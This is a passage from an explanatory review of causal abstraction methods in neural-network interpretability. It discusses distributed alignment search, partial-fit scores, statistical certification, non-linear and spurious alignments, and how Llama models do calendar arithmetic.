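Xia and Bareinboim resolve this by treating "cheap" as a random choice between plans 1 and 2, in the proportions each company offers them. At the first company, four in five cheap plans are plan 1, so claims succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At the second company the proportions are reversed, which gives 0.26. A hard intervention on H corresponds to a soft intervention on L, because the plan still depends on the company. H also needs a direct link from the company to whether a claim succeeds, although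 in L the company affects claims only through the plan.

They call the result a projected abstraction and give an algorithm that constructs it from a complete description of L. H agrees with L on every question about probabilities that H's variables can express, including questions about interventions. But this agreement depends on how people choose among the cheap plans. If a new rule moved all of the first company's customers on cheap plans to plan 2, H would still predict 0.74, but the true figure would be 0.1. The prediction is off by 0.16 for plan 1 and 0.64 for plan 2, an average of 0.256 under the original proportions. A graded measure would count this gap as an error, while the new definition makes it part of H's randomness.

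In rounded addition, the same approach would add hidden last digits to H. For 20 and 10, H would then give 30 with probability 55% and 40 with probability 45%, exactly matching L's distribution. But if H draws its hidden digits independently of the real ones, the two models disagree on 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5% of individual sums, and the mean error rises from 4.5 to 4.95.

### Bounding the error by the training loss

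In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) keep the error and try to reduce it through training. Researchers usually propose H themselves and then test it, which is difficult if nobody knows how the system might work. This method instead learns H from measurements of L with and without interventions. The method assumes that the low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors, which become the variables of H.

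Saulus and colleagues define the error as the distance between the translated state of L and the state of H, averaged over interventions and inputs. H passes if this error is at most η. An upper limit is correct here because a smaller distance means closer agreement. The definition assumes that both models receive the same external inputs.

They prove that training controls this error if every learned mechanism is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. A linear function of the training objective then bounds the mean distance. They write the objective as a log-likelihood, which training increases, so the bound has to refer to its negative, the loss.

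The theorem gives no constants, so it cannot be used to work out how large the error is for a given loss. The bound must include an added constant as well as a multiple of the loss, because the loss can be negative and a distance cannot. In an experiment on small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6, the average loss was −0.30. The main experiments test whether the learned factors match known or expected ones. In the multiples-of-6 networks, one factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number was even. This suggests that the method found a meaningful variable, but it does not measure how closely the learned H follows the network under interventions.

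## What a partial fit shows about a neural network

Suppose a network and an algorithm agree under 70% of interchange interventions. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether the algorithm is a mostly correct description of the network or a completely misleading one. The score is consistent with both, because the algorithm might describe the network exactly on most inputs and fail on the rest, or it might be wrong everywhere and often agree by coincidence.

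In papers from 2020 and 2021, Geiger and co-authors avoided interpreting partial fits by looking for the largest set of inputs on which the fit was perfect. This standard proved too rigid, because a single failed intervention disqualified a set.

### Learning an alignment

Before measuring any fit, a researcher needs an alignment. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and co-authors introduced in 2023, learns one by training. It looks for a rotation of a layer's activations after which a few of the new coordinates play the role of a high-level variable. If the columns of a matrix R are the chosen directions, a distributed interchange intervention turns the base activations h_b into

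h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b),

where h_s are the source activations. Rᵀ reads the chosen coordinates, and R writes the difference back into the base run. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm determines what the output should be after the swap, and training adjusts R to make the network more likely to give that output. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of directions.

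### Adding three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, until it could add three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10 without error on all 1,000 possible inputs. They compared the network with seven algorithms, each of which stores one intermediate quantity. The table shows the output each algorithm requires for the base 1 + 2 + 3 when the stored quantity is replaced with its value from the source 4 + 6 + 9.

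| Stored quantity | Value on the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Y | 6 | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| Z | 9 | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| X + Y | 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| X + Z | 13 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 19 | 19 |

DAS searched every layer for a 256-dimensional subspace that could hold each quantity. Up to layer 4, the algorithms that store a single number fit well, so the network has not yet combined the numbers. By layer 11, only the algorithm that stores the total fits. In the layers between, all the algorithms fit only partially, except the one that stores the total. X + Y fits better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to X, but not Z, when it reaches Y.

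The algorithm that stores the total scores 100% at every layer, even the first, where the network has not added anything. The swap passes if it makes the network give the source's answer, and copying enough information about the source input achieves this whether or not the layer has computed the sum. A perfect score is therefore informative only if the algorithm could have failed. Pîslar and colleagues call this algorithm the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps between input and output.

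A partial score should also be compared with a baseline, since even neurons with no effect could score 56% on the equality task. Here, a subspace with no effect would match the X-storing algorithm only when the base and the source have the same X, which is 10% of combinations. A score of 70% would be far above this baseline.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the network may work differently on different inputs, so they combine several algorithms into one model. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is 4 to 6, and use the trivial model when X is larger. They define a combined model's strength as the share of inputs it assigns to a non-trivial algorithm. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Using one of the other algorithms for every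 input raises strength to its maximum but usually lowers faithfulness.

To find a good assignment, they first build a graph for each non-trivial algorithm, whose nodes are the inputs. Any two inputs allow two interventions, since either can be the base. The link between the two inputs has weight 1 if both interventions succeed, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. The average weight within a set of inputs is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on that set.

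They then choose a faithfulness threshold, such as 0.9. For each algorithm, the procedure adds inputs, starting with the best-connected, as long as the average faithfulness stays at or above the threshold. It assigns the largest resulting set to the algorithm that produced it, then repeats with the remaining inputs. Any inputs that no algorithm can cover go to the trivial model. This greedy method is fast but may miss the largest possible set.

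In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but not at 0.8.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". Each expression has two truth values, an "and" or an "or", and three places for an optional "not", which gives 64 inputs. In layer 10, at perfect faithfulness, single algorithms covered at most about half the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% and one covered 88%. At a faithfulness of 0.8, every single or combined algorithm covered all the inputs.

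These figures look weaker beside a baseline. For the algorithm that stores X, a subspace with no effect on the network would score 75%, because the swap changes the algorithm's output in only a quarter of cases. The source has a different X half the time, and X affects the answer on only half the inputs (in "X and Y", for instance, it makes no difference when Y is False). On the 32 inputs where X makes no difference, the same subspace would score 100%.

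A second algorithm, which stores X after its optional "not", would cover 16 of the remaining 32 inputs in the same way, those on which the stored value is True. Swapping equal values changes nothing, so two subspaces with no effect could reach the 50% and 75% that Pîslar and colleagues report for these algorithms. This doesn't show that the subspaces in GPT-2 have no effect, but the coverage figures cannot rule it out. The 88% is harder to explain this way, because two such subspaces could cover at most 75% with that pair of algorithms.

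Pîslar and colleagues did not test their partitions on separate interventions. They used the same graph to select the inputs and to compute the score, which favours inputs that happened to match. The score also leaves out swaps between inputs assigned to different algorithms. They also give no rule for which inputs go to which algorithm; the split by the size of X is only an illustration. Without a rule, the partition only lists the inputs on which an algorithm matched the network, and it cannot be used to predict how the network will treat a new input.

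### Confidence in a measured score

Pîslar and colleagues could test every pair of inputs, but larger tasks require sampling. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) provides statistical guarantees for scores such as IIA. The researcher must first state which distribution of inputs and interventions the score refers to. If the researcher also fixes the number of tests n in advance, the measured score lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. By this formula, 738 tests are enough for a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

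The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose bounds hold at every possible stopping point. Other versions let the researcher concentrate on likely failures, or correct for picking the best of several explanations.

One experiment simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each remaining unit had a 0.1 probability of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to certify a score of at least 90%. When the probability was 0.5, agreement fell to 68.9%. The two networks were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the choice of interventions.

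Asiaee points out that the method certifies the estimate but does not establish whether the explanation captures the causal structure. An algorithm could therefore have a certified score near 100% and still be a poor explanation.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how this can happen when the alignment no longer has to be a rotation. They allow any one-to-one function of a layer's activations, however complicated, and prove that some such function gives a perfect fit under interchange interventions between any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

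- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a separate place.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activations identify the input, the function can in effect recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, it can return activations that lead to the required output. The function then computes the algorithm, while the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce each answer.

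The theorem does not establish whether training can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues tried it on language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They reached 100% IIA with a flexible non-linear function on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models could not do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only on the fully trained model.

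The non-linear functions worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in training, but IIA was low when they had not. In another experiment, on the hierarchical equality task, the non-linear functions fitted two algorithms almost perfectly at every layer. IIA for a third algorithm, which stores the first object itself, stayed near 50%, so training can fail to find a perfect alignment even when one exists.

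Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to this theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely. In the paper's account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations of its variables one allows. That choice also determines which operations on the network count as setting a high-level variable.

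The hierarchical equality task illustrates this. One circuit is the usual algorithm, with a variable for whether each pair matches. A second circuit has this variable only for the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A translation can still construct the missing variable, since the second pair matches exactly when the first result equals the final answer. Setting the first result to False while leaving the second pair alone then requires both setting the first result to False in the second circuit and replacing the mechanism for the final answer with one that computes "the second pair does not match".

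Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count even such translations as implementation, because they allow, in principle, complete control of the system in the algorithm's terms. But they think some implementation claims explain little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further training. If a child has learned to compare any two pairs, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace faces. A translation that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect this.

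They also write that multi-layered non-linear networks could not learn the alignments in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, but this is true only of the algorithm that stores the first object. The failure on unfamiliar names better supports their view that an explanation has to generalise.

### Good scores through spurious pathways

The problem remains when alignments are restricted to linear functions. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that link two unrelated directions in a network, one that separates the inputs by some property and another that controls the output.

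Suppose one coordinate G records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and another coordinate N controls the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". Both subjects are singular, so (G, N) is (−1, −1) for the man and (1, −1) for the woman. A linear alignment can use G and N − G as its two variables. Copying G from the woman to the man while holding N − G at the man's value of 0 gives (1, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The alignment created this link between gender and the verb, since gender has no effect on the verb in the network.

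Sutter and colleagues prove that invertible linear maps can do this whenever the two directions exist and the inputs are far enough apart along them. Rotations can do it too, under stricter conditions. The theorem also needs the network to give the algorithm's output without intervention, an assumption they do not list. Copying an input's value onto itself changes nothing, so the network would still give "is" for the woman where the algorithm requires "are".

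They found such a link between gender and verb number in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. Their more worrying case concerns a plausible algorithm for two-digit addition, which stores whether the last digits add up to 10 or more. They do in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11, so replacing the value stored for the first sum with the value stored for the second should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A slightly more flexible map, which adds a linear transformation of two coordinates after the rotation, appeared to find it.

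Further tests suggested that the carry variable was spurious. Removing the two-dimensional subspace lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The same kind of map could also make the supposed carry change the sum by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, whereas a real carry changes the sum only by 10. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way.

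### Predicting results on another task

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), including Geiger as a senior author, used DAS with rotations to study how the same Llama model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model might move around a circle of twelve months, or it might compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

They trained separate alignments for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. In the three calendar tasks, IIA for both inputs to the calculation was above 95% just before the block of neurons in layer 18. After it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%. Ordinary addition showed the same pattern. These results located the calculation but did not show which method the model used, since both methods combine a month with a number to get another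 month.

To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied activations from one task to another, which they had not done when training the alignments. If the model uses ordinary addition, activations from "6 + 8 =" should change the answer to any question about months to February. On questions about months, these swaps worked about as often as the model answers correctly on its own. The success rate was at least 40% on each of the three calendar tasks, compared with one in seven for randomly guessing a day of the week.

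Copying in the other direction, from months to addition, gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers even though both correspond to September, and a circle of twelve months would not explain that difference. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, copying produced the correct sum in 63% of interventions. Many of its errors therefore came from converting the sum to a month, not from the addition.

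They also identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that block, that help with addition in all four tasks. Groups of these neurons track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. To change the model's answers by editing these cycles directly, they had to amplify the cycles tenfold, which suggests that the cycles may not be enough on their own to override the rest of the computation.
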